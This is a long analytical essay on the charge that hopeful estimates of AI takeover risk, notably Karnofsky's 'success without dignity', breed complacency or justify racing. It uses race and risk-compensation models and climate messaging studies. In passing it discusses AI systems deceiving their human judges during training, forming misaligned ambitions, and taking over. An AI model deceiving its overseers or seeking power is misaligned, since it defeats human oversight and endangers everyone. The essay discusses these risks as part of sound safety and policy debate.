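# The Charge That Optimism About AI Risk Breeds Complacency and Justifies Racing

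## The view that ordinary effort might be enough, and the charge against it

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence share a central fear of misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system pursues control or resources against the wishes of the people responsible for it and, in the worst case, takes over. They disagree widely about how likely that is. Some, here called pessimists, think catastrophe is nearly certain unless AI development stops or safety work changes radically. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Others, here called moderates, think the risk is serious but believe incremental work can reduce it. They include Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long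 report on the risk while at Open Philanthropy. Both later joined Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

In 2023 Karnofsky argued that humanity might avoid an AI takeover with ordinary effort and some luck. Critics of such claims often think they are wrong, but also say that making them does harm. According to the complacency charge, people who hear that ordinary effort might be enough try less or accept lower standards. According to the license charge, safety-minded people take the same message as a justification for building frontier models themselves, and so end up racing. Racing here means developing more capable AI faster than they think is safe, or faster than they otherwise would, because rivals are doing so.

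The state of the industry has made the complaint more pressing. In September 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, an Axios article, described executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Some of those people entered the industry because they thought AI was dangerous. If a hopeful estimate of the odds helped persuade them to enter, it has affected the industry as well as the debate among bloggers.

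### What Karnofsky argued

Karnofsky was answering Yudkowsky. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that humanity would not solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), or even try very hard, and that those working on it should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubled a minuscule chance of survival earned one bit of dignity even though the chance still rounded to zero. He did not recommend giving up, and he rejected both public panic and soothing lies, but he admitted to trying a little less hard than he had when survival looked more like an even bet. He also predicted that nobody would listen to the people who understood the problem, because "more comforting voices" would suit whatever agenda was current.

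Karnofsky replied in March 2023 with the idea of "success without dignity", his phrase for avoiding AI takeover even though society handles the risk badly. He had already published stories in which a leading AI company and a standards organisation made many good choices and averted catastrophe. This time he did not assume such good choices. He supposed that the communities and research fields devoted to existential risk from misaligned AI would grow essentially no further in size or influence and would produce no highly surprising insights. Even in this "minimal-dignity" future, he wrote, humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover, which he defined in a footnote as more than 10%.

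The claim that ordinary effort might be enough is modest, and someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 85% can accept it. It also covers only takeover, not the other ways AI might go wrong. Karnofsky thought the burden of proof lay with his opponents, since takeover is a fairly specific event and his assumptions do not constrain the future very much.

His hope has two stages. In the first, developers build AI systems that are safe and roughly as capable as people ("human-level-ish", in his word). He thought the usual training method, in which a developer trains a model on a mass of text and then uses reinforcement learning to reward outputs that human judges approve, would probably be dangerous by default. But he thought the result depended on things that nobody could yet predict. Training would reward deceit if a model could often score better by fooling its judges, but the model might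 end up doing what its supervisors intended if such chances were rare. They would be rarer if judges checked each step of a long task rather than only the outcome. It was also unclear whether a capable model would form large ambitions of its own. He took it as a good sign that the models of early 2023 had been trained heavily on text and had undergone very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed that the balance would get worse. He also listed countermeasures that needed luck but no breakthrough, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, or attacking models in tests to bring out bad behaviour and then training it away.

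A safe system does not end the danger, because somebody can still build a more capable and less safe one. So in the second stage people use the safe systems to do alignment research, demonstrate danger, and monitor and enforce standards. Karnofsky imagined several ways this could keep misaligned systems rare compared with aligned ones. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working on far more capable systems. Governments might impose strict controls after a stark demonstration of danger. AI systems might become so good at patching security holes that people could contain even an extremely capable system. In an interview later in 2023 with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, he conceded that there was "a lot to hate" about leaving the problem to AI systems in the middle of an upheaval. He still thought it could work, since a few months of their work might equal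 thousands of years of human alignment research.

Karnofsky named the three objections he heard most often. AI might far surpass its supervisors before they have any safe human-level systems to help them. Human-level ability may be very hard to get without ambitious, misaligned aims. And attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He gave each objection less than a 50% chance of being right. But if each chance is close to 50%, the objections are independent, and any one of them is enough for disaster, the chance that all three are wrong is only about one in eight. This calculation is not Karnofsky's, and the independence is doubtful, but the result is close to his floor of 10%, so a reader can accept most of his argument and still be very pessimistic.

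The two stages rest on an intuition about how anything gets done. He wrote that most successful human ventures look like dumpster fires from close up. His examples were organisations he had helped build, the eradication of smallpox, the subsidised growth of solar power, and the absence of any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945. He expected the handling of AI to look the same, with standards that companies can game, imperfect security, and reckless people inside even the best laboratories. Such flawed measures may still work, as a bednet full of holes may still keep off malaria. But his examples are all successes, so they show that messy effort can work and tell us little about how often it does. The smallpox campaign could also recover from a bad year, whereas pessimists doubt that humanity could recover from an AI takeover.

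Karnofsky anticipated the complacency charge, writing near the top of the piece that his argument was "not meant to make anyone relax". He saw it as a reason for effort, because humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve, the S-shaped relation between effort and the chance of success, and so every improvement helps. When he restated the view later that year, he added that a nontrivial chance of survival is obviously not good enough. He is also not an optimist in the everyday sense. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he rated humanity's handling of AI "pretty close to a 0" on a scale of ten, while giving roughly even odds that things go well regardless.

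He was more equivocal about building AI. In 2023 he wrote that some things risk making the situation worse and "still might be right to do". His example, in a footnote, was "working for an AI lab and speeding up AI". Pessimists can read that as an admission that such work could make things worse or as permission to do it anyway, and it is fairly plainly both.

### The charge as a chain of claims

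Critics seldom spell out how a hopeful message is supposed to cause harm. Put in order, the claims are these:

1. People hear the message as reassurance, whatever caveats come with it.
2. They then try less, or developers settle for lower safety standards.
3. Safety-minded people come to regard building frontier models as permissible.
4. With their talent and money in the field, development speeds up.
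5. The message therefore raises the risk of catastrophe.

Optimism about AI risk could make people work less hard, and it could make them feel justified in racing, but either effect can occur without the other. A researcher who joins a frontier developer because she thinks the odds can be improved may work harder than she ever has. So Karnofsky's disclaimer answers only the charge of complacency. Telling people that every bit of effort counts does nothing to discourage them from building frontier models, and it may encourage them if they count helping a careful company stay competitive as part of the effort.

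Critics who conclude that the message raises the risk also tend not to say what they are comparing it with. It might raise the risk compared with silence or only compared with a message of near-hopelessness, and these are different claims. The message may have led some people into alignment research by making the work seem worth doing, so a critic has to show that the harm outweighs that benefit.

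No prominent pessimist seems to have named Karnofsky's 2023 argument and made every step of this charge against it. The charge has to be pieced together from scattered posts and comments, most of which are about someone else. Readers who commented on Karnofsky's post mainly disputed whether his argument was true, and some were more hopeful than he was.

The closest match to the complacency charge is a complaint about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed an essay by Amodei. He took its central message to be that AI might kill everyone and should be taken seriously, but not too seriously, and that nobody should speak too plainly or call for anything too costly. He added that Amodei in the end affirms his commitment to racing. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds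 It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they quote a passage by Amodei about AI hastening democracy and Enlightenment values, and call it a strange way to present a technology that its builder thinks has a 10 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic for civilisation. Both complaints are about the head of a company writing about his own product, whereas Karnofsky was a grantmaker in March 2023, though already married to Anthropic's president.

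The license charge applies more directly to Karnofsky, but because of his job. He told Wiblin that a lot of people think working at an AI company is "just inherently unethical" because anyone who races is part of the problem. He disputes the premise because he thinks most of the other players don't want to slow down. As evidence of falling standards, critics can point to the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The critical review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and that Karnofsky advocated the changes. The review is about trust and broken promises, so anyone who blames the changes on his estimate of the odds needs separate evidence for that link.

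### Three accusations that need different evidence

The dispute is hard to follow partly because critics shift between saying that the hopeful view is false, that voicing it is harmful even if it is true, and that people hold it because it suits them.

Whether the view is false depends on how AI models behave under training, how quickly their abilities outrun human supervision, and whether defenders can keep pace with attackers, not on how an audience reacts. One reader who commented on the 2023 argument disputed the view itself, observing that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects, and citing social media and the food industry as examples. Given that record, the reader thought a good outcome would require a radical change for the better, not just the absence of a catastrophe. This is a reasonable reply to Karnofsky's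 claim about the burden of proof, though the reader granted that nobody gets very far by arguing from such general expectations. Even a decisive refutation of the view would not settle whether it does harm, since someone can hold a false belief without it changing what anyone builds.

To show that a true message does harm, a critic needs evidence of what readers took from it, what they did next, and what they would have done otherwise. Progress or failure in alignment research does not provide that evidence. The accusation is also awkward for Yudkowsky's side, because he wrote in 2022 that if good people were liars, their words would stop carrying information and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. Someone who believes that cannot consistently ask Karnofsky to profess a despair he does not feel. A critic can still ask him to keep quiet or change his emphasis,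 but that is a much smaller request than the rhetoric of complacency suggests. Mowshowitz's complaint about Amodei, for example, is largely about emphasis.

The accusation of convenience concerns how people came to their beliefs, and Yudkowsky has made it explicitly. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguished "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, from "moderates", who look for cheap measures that AI companies might adopt. He argued that moderates have to get their facts right because their audience, company staff, will notice bluffing. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the moderates around Open Philanthropy were "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". Yudkowsky cited a forecast that put the median arrival of human-level AI at 2050, and Carlsmith's estimate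 of a 5% risk, which he said assumed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI.

Other commenters pointed out that Carlsmith's figure referred to strong incentives to build a narrower class of system. Yudkowsky accepted the correction but did not withdraw the diagnosis. Another reader objected that calling an error obvious afterwards adds no evidence to having predicted it beforehand. Someone also replied that the word "moderate" was causing some confusion, since a person can adopt moderate strategies without holding moderate beliefs. Shlegeris's own view is not a nice-sounding one, since he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

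Evidence that someone holds a view because it is convenient would have to come from their biography and track record, such as whether they held it before they had anything to gain from it and whether their errors consistently lean in the comfortable direction. These are fair questions to ask about Karnofsky because he has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, as he disclosed in 2023. Shlegeris concedes that working with AI companies tends to make people too friendly towards them, and that working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgment. A bad answer would be a reason to give less weight to Karnofsky's bare estimate of more than 10%, but it would not change how good his arguments about training and deployment are.

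He wrote in 2023 that people who believe only a miracle can save us tend to conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant researchers with unexpected ideas. He thought this conclusion might in turn be self-serving for those who dislike public relations, networking and regulators, and would rather spend their days on revolutionary intellectual inquiry. He did not offer much evidence for this either.

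## When a lower estimate of danger reduces effort, and when it raises it

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both use the logistic success curve to judge how much effort is worth, and both think it is worth most where the curve is steep. They disagree about where on the curve humanity stands. The same hopeful message can give one listener a reason to work harder and another a reason to relax, depending on where each already thought humanity stood.

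### The value of effort along the curve

Suppose the chance of success, S, rises with effort, x, along the logistic curve S = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A little more effort then raises S in proportion to the curve's slope, S(1 − S), which is 0.0196 when S is 2%, 0.25 when S is 50% and 0.0475 when S is 95%. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, an extra hour of work is therefore worth almost thirteen times as much at 50% as at 2%. If she comes to think success is 95% likely, the hour loses about four-fifths of that value but is still worth more than twice as much as at 2%.

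Yudkowsky's bits of dignity describe the same curve in other units. One bit doubles the odds of survival, which raises a 2% chance to 3.9%, a 50% chance to 67% and a 95% chance to 97.4%. He gave the flatness of the curve at low odds as part of his reason for trying less hard. If lowering your estimate of survival from even odds to almost none is a reason to do less, then raising it from almost none to even odds should be a reason to do more.

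For an altruist, a change of mind lowers the value of effort only if it leaves her further from even odds than she was before. A listener who accepts the roughly even odds that Karnofsky gave in 2025 ends up where effort is most valuable, whatever she believed before. Someone who had never worried about AI, and would have put the chance of success at 95% if asked, ought to find Karnofsky's estimate alarming. The complacency charge applies only to listeners who were already worried and who come away much more hopeful than Karnofsky is. There may be many of them, but only evidence about real audiences can show that.

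This arithmetic's main weakness is that it treats all effort as one quantity. Pessimists kept working when their estimates of success fell, but some changed what they worked on. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. Someone who thinks only a halt can save humanity will put most alignment research on a flat stretch of the curve and campaigning for a halt on a steeper one. A listener whose estimate rises from 2% to 50% may then take up alignment research and lose interest in a halt. A moderate would count that as more effort, while a pessimist would say she has given up the only kind that matters. The arithmetic doesn't show which of them is right, and nobody has measured the curve.

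### Why the two sides place humanity differently

In *Success without dignity*, his 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky rejected near-certainty of catastrophe mainly because he had heard no argument strong enough to justify it. He wrote that he could imagine becoming about 70% confident of Soares's view if he did a lot of thinking he had not done. But he doubted that most people were in a position to be certain that AI is dangerous by default, or that they should trust that Soares or Yudkowsky was.

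Even 70% confidence leaves effort worth a good deal. Suppose someone gives 70% weight to the view that the chance of success is 2% and 30% to the view that it is 50%. The expected value of a little more effort is proportional to 0.7 × 0.0196 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.089, which is four and a half times the value at the bottom of the curve. About 85% of that comes from the hopeful case. Unless she is nearly certain of the pessimistic view, most of her reason to work comes from the possibility that it is wrong. (The calculation is an illustration and not Karnofsky's.)

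Yudkowsky had already objected to something close to this. He warned against planning as if a comfortable falsehood were true because the stakes would be higher if it were. People who do this, he argued, rarely stop at one. They assume away the next unpleasant fact too, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. Three independent assumptions with a 30% chance each have less than a 3% chance of all being true. He thinks humanity is more likely to survive if people plan for the grim world they expect and are ready to use any unexpected good luck. This seems fair as a warning about how people behave. But giving the hopeful case a weight of 30% is different from assuming it is true, and the person in the example still thinks she probably lives in the bad world.

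His own placement depends on heavy discounting. He expects alignment to be like rocketry or computer security, only worse, with unforeseen errors ruining most plans. He wrote that a plan that looks sure to work even to him might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one that seems to have a 40% chance has no chance. He is similarly pessimistic about institutions. He expects that if a researcher warned that a system might be planning to deceive its makers, managers would press on because rivals were close behind. He also expects that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world a year or so later.

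On this view, success requires many things to go right together, whereas Karnofsky describes several developments, any one of which might be enough. If success has five independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, the chance of success is 3%. If it needs only one of five independent opportunities to work out, each with a 10% chance, the chance of success is 41%. Neither man's argument is this simple, since Karnofsky's opportunities mostly come after a first stage that also has to go well, and failures in one place make failures elsewhere more likely. Still, much of the disagreement about the curve is about which of these two calculations to use.

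### A developer that also wants to win

An altruist gains only if humanity survives, but a company in a race also gains by finishing first, and precautions may slow it down. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how much difference this makes.

A developer chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its rival takes no precautions. The developer wins the race with chance w = 0.5 − 0.3s, so full precautions cut its chance of winning from 50% to 20%. This loss represents its safety tax, the money, time or performance given up to make a system safer. The developer believes that an AI built without precautions would cause catastrophe with probability b, and that precautions reduce this to b(1 − s). It wants to win and survive, so it maximises w(1 − b(1 − s)).

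A slight increase in s makes a win safer, but it also makes winning less likely. At the best level the two effects balance:

b(0.5 − 0.3s) = 0.3(1 − b(1 − s))

Solving for s gives s = (0.8b − 0.3)/(0.6b). When b is 37.5% or less, the developer takes no precautions. The table shows the results for three levels of belief. Overall risk equals the true danger multiplied by (1 − ws), because it includes the chance that the rival wins.

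| Danger the developer believes in | Precautions (s) | Chance of winning | Risk if it wins, true danger 80% | Overall risk, true danger 80% | Overall risk, true danger 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.71 | 29% | 23% | 64% | 40% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 40% | 53% | 69% | 43% |
| 30% | 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Suppose the true danger is 80% and a hopeful message persuades the developer that it is 50%. The developer then more than halves its precautions, and the risk from its own AI rises from 23% to 53%. Overall risk rises much less, from 64% to 69%, because the reckless rival usually wins either way.

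The last column shows that an accurate estimate can lead to more risk than an exaggerated one. If the true danger is 50%, a developer that knows this runs an overall risk of 43%, while one that wrongly believes the danger is 80% runs a risk of 40%. Counting only the cases where the developer wins, the risks are 33% and 15%. The accurate developer accepts extra danger to everyone for a better chance of winning, and the other developer's exaggerated fear happens to offset that willingness.

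An altruist running the same company would want to avoid catastrophe and would not care who wins. She minimises b(1 − ws), and her best choice is s = 0.83 whatever the value of b. She stops short of full precautions because they would let the reckless rival win too often. Lowering her estimate of the danger from 80% to 50% therefore doesn't change her precautions. In this model, a lower estimate weakens precautions only if the person in charge cares about winning for its own sake.

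The result also depends on who hears the message. Suppose both developers choose their precautions in the same way, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between their levels of precaution, so that two equally careful developers have even chances. If both believe the danger is 80%, both take full precautions and the model's risk falls to zero. If both believe it is 50% when it is really 80%, each chooses s = 0.67 and the risk is 27%. Optimism across the whole industry thus adds 27 percentage points to the overall risk, compared with the five points that one company's optimism added when its rival was reckless anyway. Critics of hopeful messages therefore have a better case if the messages reach companies that would otherwise restrain one another.

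### What makes a race dangerous

Formal models of the AI race go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

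The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, in three cases: teams know nothing about anyone's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. In the first case, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, while a larger μ makes it safer, because reducing safety gains a team little when skill decides the outcome. The table gives the probability of disaster for a few settings, calculated from the paper's formulas.

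| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

"Racing to the Precipice" reached the surprising result that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader skimps on safety if the runner-up is close. In 2013 the paper judged real AI research to be close to a third case, in which no team knows even its own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Companies that publish benchmark scores with each new model are now much closer to the case in which every team knows where the others stand.

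This model does not test the complacency charge, because every team in it knows exactly what a given s will do and so cannot be wrong about the danger. But its idea of enmity explains why the developer and the altruist differ in the precaution model above, since the competitive developer has an enmity of 1 and the altruist has 0. If the developer has an enmity of 0.5, the hopeful message lowers its precautions from 0.77 to 0.58, half the earlier drop. In this simple setting, the harm done by an unduly hopeful estimate is therefore proportional to how much the developer minds losing for its own sake. A company that only fears its rival's carelessness has no enmity in this sense, though it may find that fear hard to tell apart from enmity.

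In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research that depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a logistic rule, under which a higher score only improves the odds. Their model has two states instead of several teams, and "decisiveness" measures how strongly scores affect the odds. When decisiveness is 1, a lead of half a point wins 62% of the time, and when it is 6, the same lead wins 95% of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves the chance of winning. If scores hardly affect the result, both sides choose full safety. The paper also qualified the finding that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race riskier than private knowledge. This is true only when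 decisiveness is high, since a state that can see it is hopelessly behind may stop competing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the danger of mistaken beliefs about rivals with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. The example does not involve underestimating the danger of the technology, so it cannot support the complacency charge. If anything, it is a reason for critics to examine another belief, that rivals are close and a small lead will decide everything. That belief can lead a developer to race hard even if it is very frightened of AI.

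### When safer technology leads to more risk

Among published models, those of risk compensation come closest to the complacency charge. Risk compensation means taking more risk because you believe you are better protected. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, studies it in a race between two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance at random from one period to the next. In every period it can wait or deploy the technology. The most powerful version it knows how to build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a shared disaster, which is worse for a state than losing. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. Deployment is completely safe at the top level of knowledge, so states have a reason to wait.

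In one of the paper's examples, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version of the technology if each such deployment has less than about a 17% risk of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% the trailing state can hold back, and above 20% the leader can wait too. If the trailing state then draws level, both deploy a weaker version. Making the technology safer therefore makes each deployment less likely to cause a disaster, but it may also make the states willing to deploy something they had been too frightened to use. In the paper's examples, total risk is lowest when the most powerful version is either very safe or very dangerous. When the model has more than one equilibrium, the paper reports the safest, so the effect does not depend on the states failing to coordinate on a better one.

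An overly hopeful message could do more harm than this. Suppose the real risk per deployment stays at 21% but both states come to believe it has fallen to 16%. They would switch to deploying their most powerful versions, as they would after a real improvement, but each deployment would be as dangerous as before. This is only an inference from the model, which does not include mistaken beliefs. Results about safety research bear on arguments about optimism because developers respond to the danger they believe in, and a false belief makes them more reckless without the added safety that might have partly offset it.

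A related model by Trager, Paolo Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe has firms in place of states. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive tool, and the group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align. Every company learns of it, yet several years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before. AI has become safer at any given level of performance, but the companies have used the improvement to build more powerful systems and get ahead of one another. The group notes that seatbelts and bicycle helmets may also lead people to take more risks, though usually not enough to cancel the whole benefit, and that competition makes the effect stronger.

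The group adds two qualifications that help Karnofsky. First, a safety breakthrough can raise total risk only if it applies at every level of performance and the winner is determined by one particular formula, a combination the group thinks very unlikely in practice. Losing most of the benefit is the more realistic worry. Second, companies that ignore safety altogether already build the most powerful systems they can, so they have little room to take more risk in response to good news, and safety improvements always help in their case. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly limits its warning about risk compensation among states to cases where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

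The charge is weaker if AI companies already race as recklessly as they can, as some pessimists commonly argue, because a hopeful estimate then cannot make them much worse. Similarly, in the precaution model, a developer that already believes the danger is below 37.5% has no precautions left to abandon. The charge applies most strongly to developers that are somewhat careful and could become less so, namely the safety-minded companies that Karnofsky and his colleagues were most likely to influence.

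Giving careful developers more resources may not avoid the problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, and computes how they would respond to changes in the price of computing power. In the model, subsidising the more safety-conscious developers did not reliably improve safety when they were only slightly more careful than their competitors. So even if someone correctly believes that their favoured company is more careful than the rest, it does not follow that helping it compete will reduce the risk. Whether the company should be in the race at all is a separate question that depends on what its rivals would do without it.

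### Morale, reputation and rules

These models all describe agents that calculate, but people do not work in proportion to S(1 − S). *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts for the sake of argument that the aim is to maximise the log odds of survival, but objects to describing this as dying with dignity. Its writer finds the phrase demotivating and depressing, and doubts that it would help people of a similar temperament pursue that aim. Karnofsky reported almost the opposite about himself. He wrote that his estimates of how long he would live were volatile and seemed to have little effect on his daily life, and he thought he would enjoy working on pessimistic assumptions at least as much as on optimistic ones. Two people are not much evidence, but they show that the same estimate can affect people in ways that the slope of the curve does not predict.

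A reputation for safety could offset some of the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions. Customers may pay more for a system they trust, and good researchers may prefer to work for a careful company. If full precautions in the model above lowered the developer's chance of winning by 10 points instead of 30, it would take all of them whether it believed the danger was 80% or 50%. The complacency charge therefore depends on the safety tax being fairly high, at least for the precautions that matter. The tax is surely low for some precautions, but not for others, such as delaying a release for months.

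People inside a company also have to accept a precaution, and they do not decide by maximising a single formula. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says that the usefulness lost to a safety measure may account for less than half of whether the measure is politically feasible. The rest could include habit, embarrassment or who proposed it. Optimism might also matter in ways that no race model represents, for example by making a cautious employee sound alarmist.

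The largest omission is probably regulation. Modeling Cooperation lists its absence among the things that make risk compensation worse. If the law required both developers in the illustrative model to choose at least s = 0.7, a true danger of 80% would leave a risk of at most 24%, however optimistic they were. Their estimates would then matter much less. They would still matter before the law was passed, because a legislator who had heard from the industry that ordinary effort might be enough could decide that no law was needed.

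## Whether hopeful or alarming messages weaken effort

In November 2025, soon after Carlsmith joined Anthropic, a writer also expressed worry about legislators in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. The writer thought that Anthropic was honest and sincerely meant to be responsible, but that it badly underestimated how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. As a result, the writer argued, the company was creating "a dangerous counter-narrative to AI safety efforts".

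According to the post, hardly anyone believes people who say that AI poses no danger. Anthropic's account is more persuasive because it admits some danger and offers a sensible-sounding plan to increase capabilities gradually, test each model and study its inner workings. The writer thought this account could be more harmful than flat denial because policymakers and talented recruits take it seriously. Tests may show that a model misbehaves without showing how to build one that doesn't, and there is no second try once AI is able to kill everyone.

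The post also predicts that if a frightening incident occurs, people may use Anthropic's account to argue against a pause and call for more safety evaluations while the companies go on building. The writer grants that Anthropic might instead produce the evidence that leads to a pause, but does not know whether this is any more likely than its methods hiding problems.

Optimism could do harm without making anyone complacent. A legislator who accepts Anthropic's account may work hard on testing rules and never consider a halt. A study that only measures how much people care would miss this harm.

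Another critic on the forum described something closer to complacency in the ordinary sense. He complained that the world, Anthropic included, acts as if "surely, we'll figure something out before anything catastrophic happens", and said that no other engineering field would accept such unearned optimism. One commenter agreed with the description and found it scary, but argued instead that most Anthropic employees are reckless because they are tech people, who are generally irresponsible. The commenter made a partial exception for senior leaders and alignment researchers. If that explanation is right, the attitude would exist even if nobody had published a hopeful estimate.

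### The reply from morale, and the case for alarm

Moderates reply that despair weakens effort too. Karnofsky contrasted the belief that only a miracle can save humanity, which he suspected suits people who dislike practical work, with his own view that "every little bit" helps. His long list of useful things included alignment research, standards, monitoring and security, as well as communicating well, knowing the current state of AI, and having a good reputation with regulators and the public. On this view, someone who will never have a brilliant insight still has plenty of useful work to do. Karnofsky also seemed to expect some readers to overwork, since he followed his remark about extra effort with a link to his advice on burnout.

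A critic can raise the same suspicion about people who enjoy networking or want to work at an AI company, since they have their own reasons to believe that these things help.

Yudkowsky was responding to lost motivation in his 2022 post. He offered dignity as a goal, "especially on an emotional level", because people could obtain it, and he warned them not to become emotionally dependent on a survival they probably wouldn't get. He and Karnofsky agree that hopelessness drains people, but Karnofsky responds by disputing the low estimate of survival, while Yudkowsky accepts it and proposes a different goal. Hope was draining too, since Yudkowsky had partly burned himself out while the odds of survival still seemed about even.

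He did not expect fear to help much either. He wrote that people do not become more reasonable or make more careful decisions as soon as they are scared, and he warned readers not to count on a sharp shock to make people sensible.

By 2025 Soares was far more hopeful about what alarm could do. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay on MIRI's website, he urged people, including those who work in policy, to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". He argued that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches them to treat it as shameful. He recalled a dinner where the boldest thing the other guests would say to an elected official was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three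 years.

Soares also thought that mild proposals undermine serious warnings. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the advice had been wrong and that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about regulation in terms of competition with China or protecting big companies. He thought they had not grasped that the bill was about extinction, and that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admitted that the episode fitted both readings.

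Soares thought the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication was better evidence that blunt speech works. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. Soares acknowledged that few of the celebrities they emailed out of the blue replied, and that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. His friend found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that blunt speech working in 2025 does not show that it would have worked in 2023. Praising a book is also very different from making an effort to reduce the risk, and none of the members of Congress who praised it in private would do so in public.

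Some people who worry about AI do not want to rely on fear. One commenter worried that scaring people into funding safety research would create bad incentives and produce little useful research. *Defeatism as disempowerment* also warns of the pitfalls of a fear-based approach, though it grants that AI is already making biological and chemical weapons easier to build. Another commenter agreed with Soares about not seeming ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience does not find it obvious.

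Advocates' impressions of what motivates people are a poor guide, and so are people's own reports. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a randomised controlled field trial, run with the British branch of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, that tested advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. Asked beforehand what would motivate them, people had said gentle and polite messages. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that urgent messages telling people what to do, shown with pictures of floods close to home, did better. Clicking on an advertisement takes little effort, so the trial isn't much evidence about sustained work. But it is a reason for caution when Karnofsky says that his mood doesn't depend on the odds, or when a reader says that talk of dying with dignity is demotivating.

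### What people do when they hear of a remedy

Climate research offers the closest controlled tests of whether reassurance weakens effort. Many people feared that the public would support emissions cuts less after hearing about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, or about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. That worry closely resembles the charge that optimism about AI risk breeds complacency.

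In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some participants in a German experiment that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could partly counter global warming. They then let everyone contribute money towards reducing emissions. Participants who had been told about the technique contributed more than those who had not. The data suggested that they saw the technique itself as a threat and gave more to avoid needing it.

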